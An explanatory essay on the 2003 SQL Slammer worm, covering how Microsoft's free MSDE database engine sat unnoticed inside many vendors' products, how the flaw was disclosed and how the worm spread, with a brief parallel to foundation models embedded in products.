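# SQL Slammer and the database engine hidden inside other products, with the parallel to embedded AI models

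## The worm, the database engine and the patch of July 2002

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. It spread across the internet on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in a Microsoft database engine, the part of a database program that stores data and answers requests for it. Microsoft sold the engine in a server product and also gave it free to other software companies, which built it into their own products. A patch had been available for six months, but many people who ran those companies' products did not know they contained the engine, so they had no reason to think the patch concerned them.

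### One engine in two packages

Customers knowingly bought and installed SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database program for servers, but people could have the free MSDE 2000 (Microsoft Desktop Engine) without having chosen it. Both used the same database engine, according to Microsoft's product documentation page *SQL Server 2000*. In *How to obtain and install SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine (MSDE 2000)*, Microsoft allowed developers to redistribute MSDE 2000 without paying royalties and presented it as an embedded database for programs that needed one on the same machine, even a Windows 98 PC. Writing for Microsoft, Kirby (2002) recommended it in *Choosing and Using MSDE 2000 as the Database Engine for Your Application* for programs that might later outgrow it, because they could move easily to SQL Server. This compatibility was a selling point, but it also meant that a flaw in the shared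 engine affected both products.

An arrangement like this involves an engine maker, here Microsoft, that writes the component, a product vendor that builds it into a product, and an owner that runs the product. Kaseya, for instance, bundled Microsoft's engine, MSDE, with its program Virtual System Administrator, so a firm that ran the program also ran the engine. Kaseya acknowledged the bundling in a statement for *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 contains stack buffer overflow in SQL Server Resolution* (2002), from the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded American centre that publishes warnings about software flaws.

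A copy that arrives as part of another product is an embedded copy. If the owner does not know about it, it is also a hidden copy. The software is the same either way, so a copy installed by the same program could be hidden in one office but not in another, where someone had read about it in the manual.

### The Resolution Service and its flaw

A computer sorts incoming network traffic by port, a number that indicates which program the data are for. SQL Server 2000 allowed several database servers, or instances, to run on one machine, each on its own port. A program connecting to an instance had to find out which port to use, so Microsoft added the Resolution Service, which listened on port 1434 and gave out the instances' port numbers. Earlier versions of SQL Server did not have this service, and Microsoft (2002) noted in its security bulletin that they did not have the flaw either.

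Data usually travel to a port by TCP or UDP. Under TCP, the sender first requests a connection and waits for the other machine to agree, an exchange called a handshake. UDP has no handshake, so the sender transmits a packet straight away and the receiving program reads whatever arrives. Because the Resolution Service used UDP, a stranger could send it a message in a single packet without logging in or waiting for an answer.

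The flaw was a buffer overflow. A program with this fault copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits, and any excess overwrites the memory next to the block. An attacker who chooses the excess bytes carefully can make the computer run them as instructions.

Random bytes would crash the database service, but an attacker could also choose bytes that would run as code with all the service's privileges. The attack also needed a program listening on port 1434, which spared some embedded copies. SQL Server 2000 always listened there, but CERT/CC (2003) noted in its advisory on the worm that not every program containing MSDE 2000 listened to the network by default.

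Microsoft delivered repairs in two forms. A patch, which Microsoft calls a security update, fixes a particular vulnerability. Microsoft defines a service pack as a tested, cumulative set of earlier fixes and updates, sometimes with additional ones. The patch for the Resolution Service could be installed only on machines that already had Service Pack 2, and Microsoft promised to include the same repair in Service Pack 3.

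### From discovery to outbreak

The British security researcher David Litchfield found the flaw in May 2002. A bank in Frankfurt had hired his firm, NGSSoftware, to attack its SQL servers, and the bank had secured them so well that he needed a new way in. According to his 2010 account, *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, he recorded the traffic of SQLPing, a small tool by Chip Andrews, and saw that it only sent a single byte with the value 2 to port 1434. He then wrote a short program to try every value from 0 to 255, and the server crashed at 8.

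Litchfield read the disassembled code and found that after the byte 8 the server expected a host name, a colon and a port number. A host name that was too long overflowed the memory. He then found that a packet with the value 10 made the server send the same byte back, so an attacker who forged the sender's address could set two servers answering each other endlessly. With the value 4, which Slammer later used, the server put whatever followed that byte into the name of an entry in the Windows registry, where Windows keeps its settings. It assembled this name in a fixed-size block of memory without checking the length. Litchfield wrote attack code, sent a copy to Microsoft with a short description, and took over the bank's servers.

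The records disagree about when Microsoft learned of the flaw. Litchfield's 2010 account dates the discovery to 22 May, but his firm's advisory, *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Unauthenticated System Compromise* (Litchfield, 2002), gives 17 May, five days earlier, as the date NGSSoftware alerted Microsoft. CERT's record gives 31 May as the date Microsoft was notified. The advisory is better evidence for when the firm contacted Microsoft, since Litchfield wrote it about two months after the event rather than eight years. CERT may have recorded its own separate notice. Whichever date is right, Microsoft had roughly two months to prepare a patch.

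Microsoft published the patch on 24 July 2002, in security bulletin MS02-039, and rated the flaw critical. NRC (2003), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice telling operators about a Slammer infection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, wrongly dates the patch to 10 July. On that day Microsoft (2002) issued another bulletin for the same two products, MS02-034, which dealt with password encryption, the bulk loading of data and registry permissions, but not the Resolution Service. The commission probably confused the two bulletins.

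The first version of MS02-039 named only SQL Server 2000. A signed copy survives in *ESB-2002.364* (2002), which the Australian security organisation AusCERT sent to its members, and it does not mention MSDE. Microsoft added MSDE 2000 to the bulletin on 25 July, one day after publication, but AusCERT had warned its members that it might not update its copy when the original changed. Litchfield's advisory of 25 July also listed only SQL Server 2000. A reader who relied on either document and did not return to Microsoft's site would have had no indication that MSDE, the free engine, was affected.

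In August 2002, Litchfield presented the flaw with Microsoft's consent at the Black Hat Briefings, a security conference in Las Vegas. He demonstrated his attack code and published it. He warned that the next big worm could exploit the flaw if people did not install the patch. Microsoft (2003) said after the outbreak that it had reissued the fix in cumulative patches, most recently in October 2002, and had recently released Service Pack 3.

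Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put the start of the outbreak slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, around 00:30 on the US east coast. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first thirty minutes, about 43 percent of them in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea. This count is a minimum, because faults in the worm's code hid some infected machines from them. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its number of victims was not exceptional, since an earlier worm, Code Red, had infected more than 359,000 machines in 2001. Slammer carried no destructive instructions and did its harm through the volume of its traffic, which contributed to failures at cash machines, at an emergency call centre near Seattle and at airlines. It has since almost disappeared. For APNIC's *Slammer* (2023),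 the network researcher John Kristoff monitored about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks and received no copies of the worm.

### The published code and the unknown author

Four days after the outbreak, Litchfield (2003) wrote to the security mailing list Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The worm used the same memory addresses and short jump, and had eight empty instructions in the same place. The rest of the code differed, and the worm only spread, whereas Litchfield's code gave an attacker remote control of the machine. He estimated that his code had saved the author about twenty minutes and thought the author could have written the worm without it.

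Security researchers and software companies had long argued about this practice. Fisher reported in *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (2003) that vendors and other critics thought sample code saved attackers work and so led to earlier attacks. Researchers replied that administrators needed the code to test their own machines. Litchfield also published his to convince people that the flaw was critical and that they should patch it no matter what. In the days after the outbreak, AP's *Internet Attack Rattles Assumptions* reported his argument that anyone able to write such a worm would have found the information anyway.

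He was less sure elsewhere. Smith (2003), in *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*, relayed a newspaper quotation in which Litchfield said he expected to stop publishing such code. Later that day he wrote on Bugtraq that he was undecided. He said the good of publishing normally far outweighed the bad, but perhaps not this time, and he feared that a future worm might disable emergency services and kill someone. More than a hundred people answered, and Litchfield told Fisher that all of them wanted him to continue. He chose to decide case by case and to allow a grace period before release. Their agreement is weak evidence, though, because Bugtraq's readers were largely people who found such code useful.

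The twenty-minute estimate is Litchfield's own, and he had an interest in a low figure. Moore and colleagues rated the programming of the worm's author as decent but not remarkable. They found that much of the worm came from the published exploit, and that the author made three minor mistakes in the random-number generator, which Litchfield's code did not supply. Such a programmer might have needed rather longer than twenty minutes to write a working attack alone. However, the advisory of July 2002 had already given the port, the decisive first byte and the method for redirecting the processor to the attacker's instructions. These details would have remained public even if Litchfield had withheld his code. The code probably saved the author some work, but it is hard to argue that it made the worm possible.

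Both sides were thinking of administrators who knew what software was on their machines and could use demonstration code to test it. Someone who did not know they had a copy of the database engine would not think to run the test. Litchfield came close to this point in his Bugtraq message, when he asked whether the people who had not patched knew that they needed to, and complained that nobody had the data.

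Nobody identified the worm's author. Microsoft called the release a criminal act and worked with the police, but there was little evidence. The code contained no signature, comments or variable names, and investigators never located the first infected machine. Some people suspected a Chinese programmer with the alias Lion, who had posted similar code a few weeks earlier. Litchfield dismissed this because Lion's version was an exact copy of his own, so the resemblance to the worm did not implicate anyone in particular.

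Naraine (2008), in *So, Who Wrote the Slammer Worm?*, reported Litchfield's later idea that two people had written the worm. Half of its code sets values in the processor by one method and the rest by another, and programmers tend to stick to one method. Litchfield called this just a theory. A single author who pasted borrowed code into new code could have produced the same mixture.

### A fault in an unknown part

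Knowing who wrote the worm would not have helped an owner who, in January 2003, did not know they had the engine. The flaw was public, the patch was free, and a researcher had predicted the worm at a conference, but this helped only people who could connect the name "SQL Server 2000" with a machine in their building.

The question has returned with foundation models, large AI models trained for general use, on which many companies build products. A hospital or bank that buys such a product may not know which model is inside it, who made the model, or whether a newly reported fault in the model affects the product. The three parties are the same as in 2003, except that a model maker replaces the engine maker. Unlike the database engine, the model often runs on its maker's computers rather than the owner's, and a patch may not be able to repair its faults.

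## How the database engine got inside other companies' products

The copies that surprised their owners in 2003 originated in an offer to programmers. At a conference in Dallas in May 1999, Microsoft (1999) announced the Microsoft Data Engine, or MSDE, a free database engine for users of its Visual Studio 6.0 programming tools. They could build it into their own products and distribute it to customers without paying for the copies. MSDE was compatible with SQL Server 7.0, the release before SQL Server 2000. The flaw was in a later version, MSDE 2000.

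### Why vendors chose it

Programmers who needed a database already had Jet, the engine that powered Microsoft Access and also came with Visual Studio. With Jet, a program opens its database as a file. Kirby described MSDE 2000 as a client/server alternative, meaning that the engine runs as a separate program and answers requests from other programs. Microsoft recommended MSDE for products that had to work around the clock, because it logged transactions, could make backups while in use and could restore a database to its state at a chosen moment. A vendor that wanted these features in a desktop product had to put a small database server on each customer's machine.

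Price mattered too. Telemate.Net Software, whose product tracked a company's network use and costs, expected free distribution of the engine to bring it more customers. It also hoped to give its partners a cheaper way to include Telemate.Net in what they sold. The partners' customers would then have had the engine inside Telemate.Net, which was itself inside the partner's product.

Vendors also valued how easily customers could move from MSDE to SQL Server. O'Reilly Software built WebBoard 4.0, a discussion-board program, on MSDE because it expected a small workgroup to try the product first and the rest of the organisation to join later. An MSDE database could not exceed two gigabytes, according to Microsoft's *Upgrading the Redistributable Desktop Engine to SQL Server*. Microsoft had a commercial reason to give the engine away, since a customer who outgrew it was likely to buy the full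 product.

### From the licence to the owner's desk

Other companies could distribute MSDE under the licence for Microsoft's developer tools. A *Master End-User License Agreement* of about 2003 let subscribers to Microsoft's developer network distribute it only as part of a product that added "significant and primary functionality". The product could not compete with Microsoft Access. The vendor had to display its own copyright notice, which also protected Microsoft's copyright, and could not use Microsoft's name, logo or trademarks to market the product.

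Microsoft probably wanted to stop vendors from suggesting that it endorsed their products, but the rule also meant that a customer comparing brochures was unlikely to see Microsoft's name linked to the database. Vendors could mention the engine in a manual, and they had to leave any notices on Microsoft's software in place. But none of the conditions on redistribution required them to tell customers that MSDE was inside. At this stage the vendor's programmers knew about the copy. Microsoft knew who subscribed to its tools, but the licence didn't require vendors to tell it which products contained MSDE, so it gave Microsoft no list of them.

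The programmers next had to package the engine, which they could get from the CD of an Office XP edition that included Access or with Visual Studio .NET. Microsoft described two methods in its installation guide. The vendor could supply Microsoft's own setup program, which installed MSDE as a separate product, or build a set of 25 merge modules, ready-made pieces of an installer, into its own setup program. The second method combined the application and the engine into one product with a single product code, the identifier Windows Installer uses to track a program. Windows Installer therefore recorded one product, although the machine had also gained a database server.

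Merge modules also meant that only the product's vendor could supply a patch for its copy of MSDE, according to *Using SQL Server Desktop Engine Merge Modules*, a page from Microsoft's manual. One computer could have up to 16 named instances of MSDE, according to the same page. Several products could each install their own copy, so an owner who found one could not assume it was the only one.

Other companies made packaging easier still. InstallShield, a tool for building setup programs, offered MSDE 2000 as a ready-made part that programmers could add through a wizard. Revenera's *InstallShield 2012 Spring Express Edition* warns that this part did not work on Windows 98 and related versions. On those machines, the setup program displayed a message that it could not install MSDE 2000, and stopped. The message showed customers the name of a component they might never have seen if the installation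 had succeeded.

Even Microsoft's own products differed in how much users learned about the database engine during setup. Visio's network tools, which found and mapped the machines on a network, needed MSDE 2000 to do this. Microsoft's *Visio Enterprise Network Tools installed with MSDE 2000 may make your computer* explains that the engine was on the CD but that users had to install it separately, so they had a good chance of knowing about it. Microsoft's *OFFXP* describes the same arrangement for Office XP. Project Server 2002 installed MSDE only if the user changed the default answer in a dialog box, according to Microsoft's *Project Server users with MSDE 2000 installed may be vulnerable*. Application Center 2000, a product for managing groups of servers, installed the engine by default, according to Microsoft's *Application Center 2000 and the Slammer Worm*.

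Some products from other vendors did the same. McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator, which companies use to manage the antivirus software on their computers, included MSDE in its default installation from version 2.0 to 3.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2003-0148*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database about a different security problem. Four days after the outbreak, Stefan Laudat (2003) wrote in the Bugtraq thread *MSDE contained in...* that ePolicy Orchestrator and Websense Reporter, both in use at his workplace, could install MSDE and usually did when people accepted the default settings.

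Three months before the worm, Kirby wrote that the engine had no user interface and ran in the background. People used it only through the application that contained it. The only tool supplied with it was OSQL, a program for typing database commands. An employee could use the application every day without knowing the engine was there. The administrator responsible for patches might not know either, especially if a colleague had run the setup.

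The engine did leave some visible signs, however. Microsoft told Visio users to stop MSDE by right-clicking an icon labelled MSSQL on the Windows taskbar. Users could also type a short command to see whether a program was listening on port 1434.

Microsoft later changed the licence and removed the merge modules from the package. Both changes came with MSDE 2000 Release A, which also included the fix for Slammer, according to a download page preserved in Legacy Update's *Microsoft Download Center Archive*.

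### How the list of carriers grew

In the first days after the outbreak, Microsoft's public list of products that contained MSDE 2000 covered only its own. Laudat hoped that Microsoft or someone else would compile a list of other companies' products.

The security researcher Chris Wysopal had begun listing the affected products a few hours earlier, on the evening of 28 January. *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products* (Wysopal, 2003) named 12, which he had gathered from discussion lists and a bulletin of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, a US government body. They included the backup program Veritas Backup Exec, the web-filtering product Websense Reporter, Crystal Reports Enterprise and the WebBoard discussion software. The list also included Compaq Insight Manager, Dell OpenManage and an HP OpenView product, all used to monitor computers and networks.

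The remaining five were security products, and according to Wysopal each contained a vulnerable version of the engine. McAfee made two of them, Centralized Virus Admin and ePolicy Orchestrator. Trend Micro made Damage Cleanup Server, which removed what viruses left behind. Internet Security Systems (ISS) made RealSecure 7.0, which monitored for intrusions, and Internet Scanner, which searched networks for machines with known weaknesses.

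Wysopal wrote that he had seen no bulletins from the vendors and that there were probably many more vulnerable products. Less than forty minutes later he posted a correction, *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products (update)* (Wysopal, 2003). It reported that on 25 January, the day of the outbreak, Veritas had told its Backup Exec customers to install the patch. Wysopal also pointed readers to a longer list at SQLSecurity.com, the website of Chip Andrews, who wrote SQLPing.

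OODA Loop reported that the list had more than 30 products on 29 January. Andrews thought that most of them probably posed a reduced danger, but he warned that MSDE was powerful and that owners had to secure it. *SQL Sapphire / SQL-Hell Slammer Worm News* (2003), a page by Gibson Research Corporation, preserves an early list of 43 names, including a security system from Chubb, a tool for administering office telephones and Microsoft's computer game Age of Mythology. Owners were unlikely to look for a database server in some of these products.

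By 28 February the SQLSecurity.com list had grown to nearly 200 entries, including payroll programs, laboratory equipment and ProfiBanka, a program from the Czech bank Komercni Banka. Ray (2003) reprinted the full list in *SQL Slammer and Other UDP Port 1434 Threats*, a paper for a security qualification. The engine had been in these products all along, and the growth of the list over those five weeks shows how slowly outsiders found out about it.

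The number of entries overstates the number of carriers. Several products appear two or three times under slightly different names, and many entries are Microsoft's own. The list also covered anything based on SQL Server or MSDE, so some products on it may have used a database the customer had bought separately. But the list depended on what people happened to discover and report, so it surely missed some carriers.

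Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure recalled a figure of about 130 third-party applications in *Patch and Pray* (Berinato, 2003), an article published seven months after the outbreak. According to Berinato, Cooper realised the extent of the problem during the first weekend, when the public lists were much shorter. Cooper may have had his own information from clients, or he may have remembered a later count. The figure is compatible with the late February list once Microsoft's products and duplicates are removed.

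Cooper also found MSDE at half of TruSecure's clients. This is a better guide to how many companies had the engine than a count of products, because one popular program could put it in thousands of offices and an obscure one in only a handful. Ray overlooked this difference when he cited the length of the product list as evidence that the worm had infected more client machines with MSDE than machines with SQL Server. The list doesn't establish that, though he may have been right.

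### What the vendors told CERT

CERT/CC asked vendors directly and published their answers in a table with its note on the flaw. In the spring of 2003, the table listed 36 organisations, with 11 marked as affected, 2 as not affected and 23 as unknown, which meant that CERT/CC had no statement from them.

The table shows no contact with any organisation except Microsoft before the outbreak. CERT contacted Cisco on 26 January 2003 and Nortel, a maker of network equipment, on 3 February. It contacted another 12 organisations on 13 February and the remaining 21 on 4 March, more than five weeks after the outbreak.

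All 21 organisations contacted in March had products on the SQLSecurity.com list of 28 February. CERT probably took their names from that list or a very similar one. If so, it relied on a consultant's website to find out which companies had shipped the component. In its note, CERT/CC correctly stated that the flaw affected any product containing MSDE 2000, but it could refer readers only to Microsoft's list for the names of those products.

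Dell, Intel, Trend Micro and ISS were among the 23 unknowns. The computer security centre of NIST, the American standards institute, was another, and it had a self-assessment tool on the SQLSecurity.com list. McAfee and Websense, both prominent in Wysopal's message, do not appear in CERT's table.

A vendor that sent CERT no statement may still have written to its customers. Veritas had done so 19 days before CERT contacted it. BindView, whose products needed either MSDE or SQL Server, told CERT that in July 2002, about 24 hours after the flaw was announced, it had given customers a tool for finding vulnerable machines. If that is accurate, BindView's customers had six months' notice. The table therefore understates what some owners could have known, and is a better measure of what an outsider could find out in one place.

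A single answer could also fail to cover all of a company's products or customers. Vigilante, a maker of security scanners, reported that its SecureScan NX shipped with MSDE, while SecureScan SP did not but needed access to a Microsoft SQL Server. Lightspeed Systems had customers with different service packs and urged those unsure of their version to telephone its support staff.

### The same name, two versions

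Kaseya and the Australian company Netwiz each shipped a component called MSDE. CERT contacted both on 4 March and recorded Kaseya as affected and Netwiz as not affected.

Kaseya told CERT that Virtual System Administrator, its program for managing other computers, contained version 8.00.194 of the engine, the first release of MSDE 2000, before any service packs. Kaseya added that a system was vulnerable if it was on a network with port 1433 or 1434 open. Including port 1433 made this description slightly too broad, but the statement gave customers both the version and the conditions under which it was vulnerable.

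Netwiz made MonTel, a program that kept accounts of a company's telephone calls. The default installation included only MSDE 1.0, the engine from the SQL Server 7.0 generation, which lacked the Resolution Service. Netwiz also supplied MonTel with Jet for small workgroups. Some customers could connect MonTel to their existing copy of SQL Server 2000, which was vulnerable. "Not affected" was true of the default installation but not of every office that used MonTel. The customers at risk had at least installed SQL Server separately, so they had reason to know about it.

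Microsoft's names made the distinction easy to miss. In an October 2002 security bulletin, Microsoft (2002) listed "Microsoft Data Engine (MSDE) 1.0" beside "Microsoft Desktop Engine (MSDE) 2000", two products with the same abbreviation. Some users called the older one MSDE 7, after the SQL Server release it came from. R. Michael Williams (2003) used that name in the same Bugtraq thread as Laudat. He wrote that the latest Websense Reporter contained the older engine and should be safe from Slammer, but he patched it anyway.

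By the end of February, the SQLSecurity.com list had a column for the database engine version. About half of the entries listed SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000, about 30 listed the older generation, and some 70 were marked "unknown". Even a listed version could conflict with other evidence.

| Product | Engine version on the list reprinted by Ray | Vendor's status in the table by CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
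| Veritas Backup Exec 9.0 | 2000 | Affected |
| Compaq Insight Manager 7 | 1.0 | Affected (HP, which named Insight Manager) |
| McAfee ePolicy Orchestrator | 1.0 | No entry |
| Trend Micro Damage Cleanup Server 1.0 | 1.0 | Unknown |
| ISS RealSecure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dell IT Assistant | 2000, 1.0 and unknown, in three entries | Unknown |
| Kaseya Virtual System Administrator | 1.0 | Affected (MSDE 8.00.194) |
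| Netwiz MonTel | 1.0 and unknown, in two entries | Not affected |

Kaseya's entry contained the most dangerous kind of mistake, because a customer who saw version 1.0 listed and knew that version was safe would have left a vulnerable copy running. MonTel's customers risked the opposite error, mistaking a safe copy for a vulnerable one, because GRC had listed the product under "Dangerous Applications" without giving a version. The three entries for Dell's IT Assistant could all be right if they describe different releases, but an owner would have had to know which release was on the machine.

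The table also casts doubt on Wysopal's list. He described all 12 products as containing vulnerable versions, but later evidence points to the older engine in at least some releases of four of them: Insight Manager, ePolicy Orchestrator, Damage Cleanup Server and Websense Reporter. He was working from other people's reports three days after the outbreak, and a false alarm did an owner less harm than a missed copy.

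An older version of a product could be safer than a newer one. WebBoard 4.0 contained the original MSDE in 1999, so it did not have the flaw. By February 2003 the product belonged to another company, Akiva, and SQLSecurity.com listed WebBoard's engine as SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000. Customers who had kept WebBoard up to date had probably acquired the flaw with an upgrade.

For Insight Manager 7, the list included a command that got the version number directly from the engine. This was more reliable than looking up the product's name, but owners would only think to run the command if they already knew the engine was there.

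## How one packet infected a machine and how fast the worm spread

The worm sent the same short message to one random internet address after another. The message infected any machine on which an unpatched SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000 received it, regardless of which company's program had installed the database engine. The worm therefore did not need a list of the products that contained the engine.

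### From one packet to thousands a second

In *Slammer: The First Blitz Worm*, Panko (2003) describes a normal request to the Resolution Service as a single byte. When Ray tried this on a test machine, the reply gave the server's name, the engine's version and the port to use.

Slammer's message was 376 bytes long, enough to overflow the service's memory and make the processor run the worm's instructions. The message contained those instructions, so the worm had nothing more to fetch. With the addressing data that every packet carries, the whole packet was 404 bytes, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' first analysis of the outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Code Red was about 4,000 bytes, and Nimda, another worm from 2001, was about 60,000.

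*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by the same team, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, lists what the instructions did next. The worm cleaned up after the overflow, located the Windows functions it needed and prepared a packet containing itself. It took its starting number from Windows' count of milliseconds since the computer had booted. Then, in an endless loop with no pauses, it calculated a new number, used it as an internet address and sent the packet there.

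An internet address of this kind is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. Most of the worm's packets went to addresses with no vulnerable machine, but this barely slowed it down. UDP has no handshake, so the worm could send each packet without waiting for a reply to the last one. Some of the random numbers were broadcast addresses, which deliver a packet to every machine on a network. The security company F-Secure pointed out that a single packet sent to such an address could infect several servers.

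Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server over TCP, so it needed a connection before it could send anything. It ran 99 threads, parts of a program that work side by side, and each one requested a connection to a random address and waited for an answer or a timeout. More threads would have helped only up to a point, because Windows needs memory for each one and time to switch between them. Weaver and colleagues put Code Red's speed at about 6 addresses a second for each infected machine. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), observed about 11.

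Slammer's speed depended on the infected machine's connection. By Weaver and colleagues' figures, each megabit per second of upload capacity carried about 280 of the worm's packets a second. The fastest infected machine the team observed directly sent 26,000 a second. The average in the early phase was about 4,000, which corresponds to a connection of roughly 14 megabits per second. That average was several hundred times Code Red's speed. UDP made such a worm easy to write, but Moore and colleagues warned that a small TCP worm could scan nearly as fast if its author separated sending requests from handling replies.

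### How the researchers measured the outbreak

Nobody could inspect every machine on the internet, so the team used network telescopes, which are sets of addresses where researchers record all incoming traffic. These work best with unused addresses, because any traffic to them is suspicious. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the team's later journal article, their telescopes effectively covered one address in 16,384. Since the worm chose its targets at random, the researchers could multiply the packets they saw by 16,384 to estimate the total.

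After about three minutes, infected machines were together sending more than 55 million packets a second. Every data set that covered a known number of addresses confirmed this figure. The most accurate record of the first minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet it received, but its recording failed temporarily after two minutes and forty seconds, near the peak of the scanning.

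The worm's own traffic limited its peak sending rate. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 packets a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The actual peak was 55 million, or about 730 per machine. Infected machines on the same connection had to share its capacity, and some networks failed altogether under the load. Weaver and colleagues found that the worm had begun to fill local connections in less than a minute.

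To count the infected machines, the team recorded the sender's address on every worm packet that reached its telescopes in the first thirty minutes, and found 74,856. The telescopes recorded when each machine first sent them a packet, not when it was infected. Many infected machines never sent them one, because of the mistakes in the worm's random-number generator.

The generator multiplied the previous number by a constant, added another constant and kept the final 32 bits. The worm's author got the added constant wrong and failed to clear a leftover value, which altered the constant further. As a result, two of the 32 bits in the target address never changed on a given machine, so no infected machine could reach more than a quarter of all addresses. Many reached fewer, because the generator came back to its starting number early and repeated its cycle. If a machine's cycle did not include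 the telescopes' addresses, the researchers could not see that machine.

These mistakes affected the count of machines much more than the estimate of total traffic. Each machine started from a different number, and its chance of starting in a particular cycle was proportional to the cycle's length, so across tens of thousands of machines, every address was about equally likely to receive a packet. The estimate of 55 million packets a second is therefore fairly reliable, while the count of 74,856 machines is a lower bound.

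Panko was almost certainly wrong when he wrote that the worm forged the sender's address. If it had, a count of sender addresses would be worthless, even as a lower bound. At the peak the telescopes would have received more than 3,000 packets a second, so random forgeries would have produced millions of different addresses in half an hour, far more than were counted.

The number of infected addresses only approximates the number of infected machines. Many internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one machine could be counted several times. In their study of Code Red, Moore, Shannon and claffy recorded about two million infected addresses over two weeks, but never more than 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. The Slammer count covered thirty minutes, which is too short for this to have inflated it much. Counting addresses can also miss machines in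 offices where many computers share one public address, so the count probably left out some of Slammer's victims.

### The growth formula

The speed of a worm that chooses addresses at random depends on how fast it scans and how many machines it can infect. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), adapted a standard model of epidemics to work it out. A single scan finds a vulnerable machine with a probability equal to the number of such machines divided by the number of addresses. Multiplying this by the number of scans a second gives the growth rate:

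rate = scans per second × reachable vulnerable hosts ÷ 2^32

A host is any computer connected to the network. The rate is the average number of new victims each infected host finds per second at the start, when nearly all the vulnerable hosts are still uninfected. For Slammer, the rate is 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 2^32, or about 0.07 a second, which is one new victim every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected hosts doubles about every 10 seconds (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the rate).

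Growth slows as the worm runs out of targets. Once it has infected half of the vulnerable hosts, half of the scans that reach a vulnerable host find one that is already infected, so each infected host finds new victims at half the original rate. The curve of infected hosts over time rises steeply and then levels off. Slammer followed this curve for about the first 40 seconds, according to Weaver and colleagues, before congestion slowed it.

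Moore and colleagues reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, which is close to the formula's 10. They called this equivalent to each infected host finding about 7 victims a minute, but at that rate the number of infected hosts doubles in about 6 seconds. Each host finds one victim every 8.6 seconds on average, and new victims start scanning at once, so they add infections of their own within that time. The 37-minute doubling time usually given for Code Red also seems to be the time each host took to find one victim. Moore, Shannon and claffy fitted a rate of 1.6 victims an hour, or one every 37.5 minutes, which means doubling in about 26 minutes.

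It is safer to compare the rates themselves.

| Worm | Scans per second from each host | Vulnerable hosts | New victims per host, by the formula | New victims per host, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 4,000 | 75,000 | 4.2 a minute | 7 a minute |
| Code Red, at the lower scanning speed | 6 | 359,000 | 1.8 an hour | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour |
| Code Red, at the higher scanning speed | 11 | 359,000 | 3.3 an hour | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour |

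The formula is right to within about a factor of two. The exact match for Code Red at 6 scans a second may be circular, because researchers can also calculate the scanning speed from the growth rate. Slammer spread faster than the formula predicts, which fits the evidence that the count of 74,856 was too low. About 125,000 vulnerable hosts would explain the measured rate, but so would 75,000 hosts that each sent about 6,700 packets a second at first. F-Secure suggested that the worm's author might have started it with a list of about a thousand vulnerable machines. Weaver and colleagues looked for signs of such a list in the growth curve and found none.

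Code Red also spread more slowly in its second outbreak, apparently because fewer hosts were vulnerable. It stopped spreading at the end of 19 July 2001 and started again on 1 August with the same code. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that each infected host infected 1.8 others an hour in July but 0.7 in August. They concluded that people had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in between.

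However, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested random samples of the July victims and found that only about 32 percent had the patch by the end of the month. By the formula, that much patching alone would have reduced the rate to about 1.2 an hour. Some internet providers had also blocked the port that Code Red used, which protected machines without repairing them. The formula counts only hosts that the worm can reach, so blocking could explain part of the difference.

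### What a hidden copy added

The formula does not depend on what owners know. The worm could hit a hidden copy on an office computer as easily as a database server that an administrator looked after every day. An infected machine scanned as fast as its connection allowed, so a hidden copy on a fast university network could spread the worm more quickly than a well-known server on a slow line. Hidden copies in one company therefore increased the danger to unpatched machines in every other company.

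Suppose that half of the 75,000 hosts had been running copies their owners didn't know about, and that the owners of all the others had installed the patch. The formula's rate would have fallen to 0.035 a second, and the doubling time would have risen to about 20 seconds. Starting from one machine and ignoring congestion, the worm would have needed about five minutes to infect half of the remaining hosts, compared with less than three minutes for half of the original 75,000. The patch would have protected the machines that had it, but the owners of the rest would still have had no time to react.

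Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect even a much smaller population of 20,000 machines in less than an hour. Attackers had previously had little reason to write a worm for so few machines, so this speed made less popular software a more attractive target.

The share of infected machines running hidden copies of the database engine is unknown. Machines running SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 sent the same worm, so researchers could not use network telescope data to distinguish them or to determine whether their owners knew the engine was installed.

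### Which embedded copies the worm could reach

CERT/CC's advisory suggested that some embedded copies were safe because they did not listen on port 1434. Ray disagreed, writing that MSDE always listened on that port, no matter how the owner had set up its other connections.

Microsoft later confirmed Ray's account in *How to help secure network connectivity for SQL Server 2000 local databases*, which states that versions before Service Pack 3a "always listen on UDP 1434, regardless of their configuration". Microsoft's *SQL Server Browser Service* explains that in this generation of the product, the database service itself gave clients the connection details. The port therefore opened whenever the engine ran. Even a copy that served only a program on the same computer accepted packets from the network, and turning off its network connections did not close the port.

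But Lister (2003) shared CERT/CC's impression. In *SQL & MSDE and Ports 1433 and 1434*, a post to a security mailing list, he reported that he had scanned most of the networks at his workplace and that only a minority of the applications that installed MSDE seemed to listen on port 1434.

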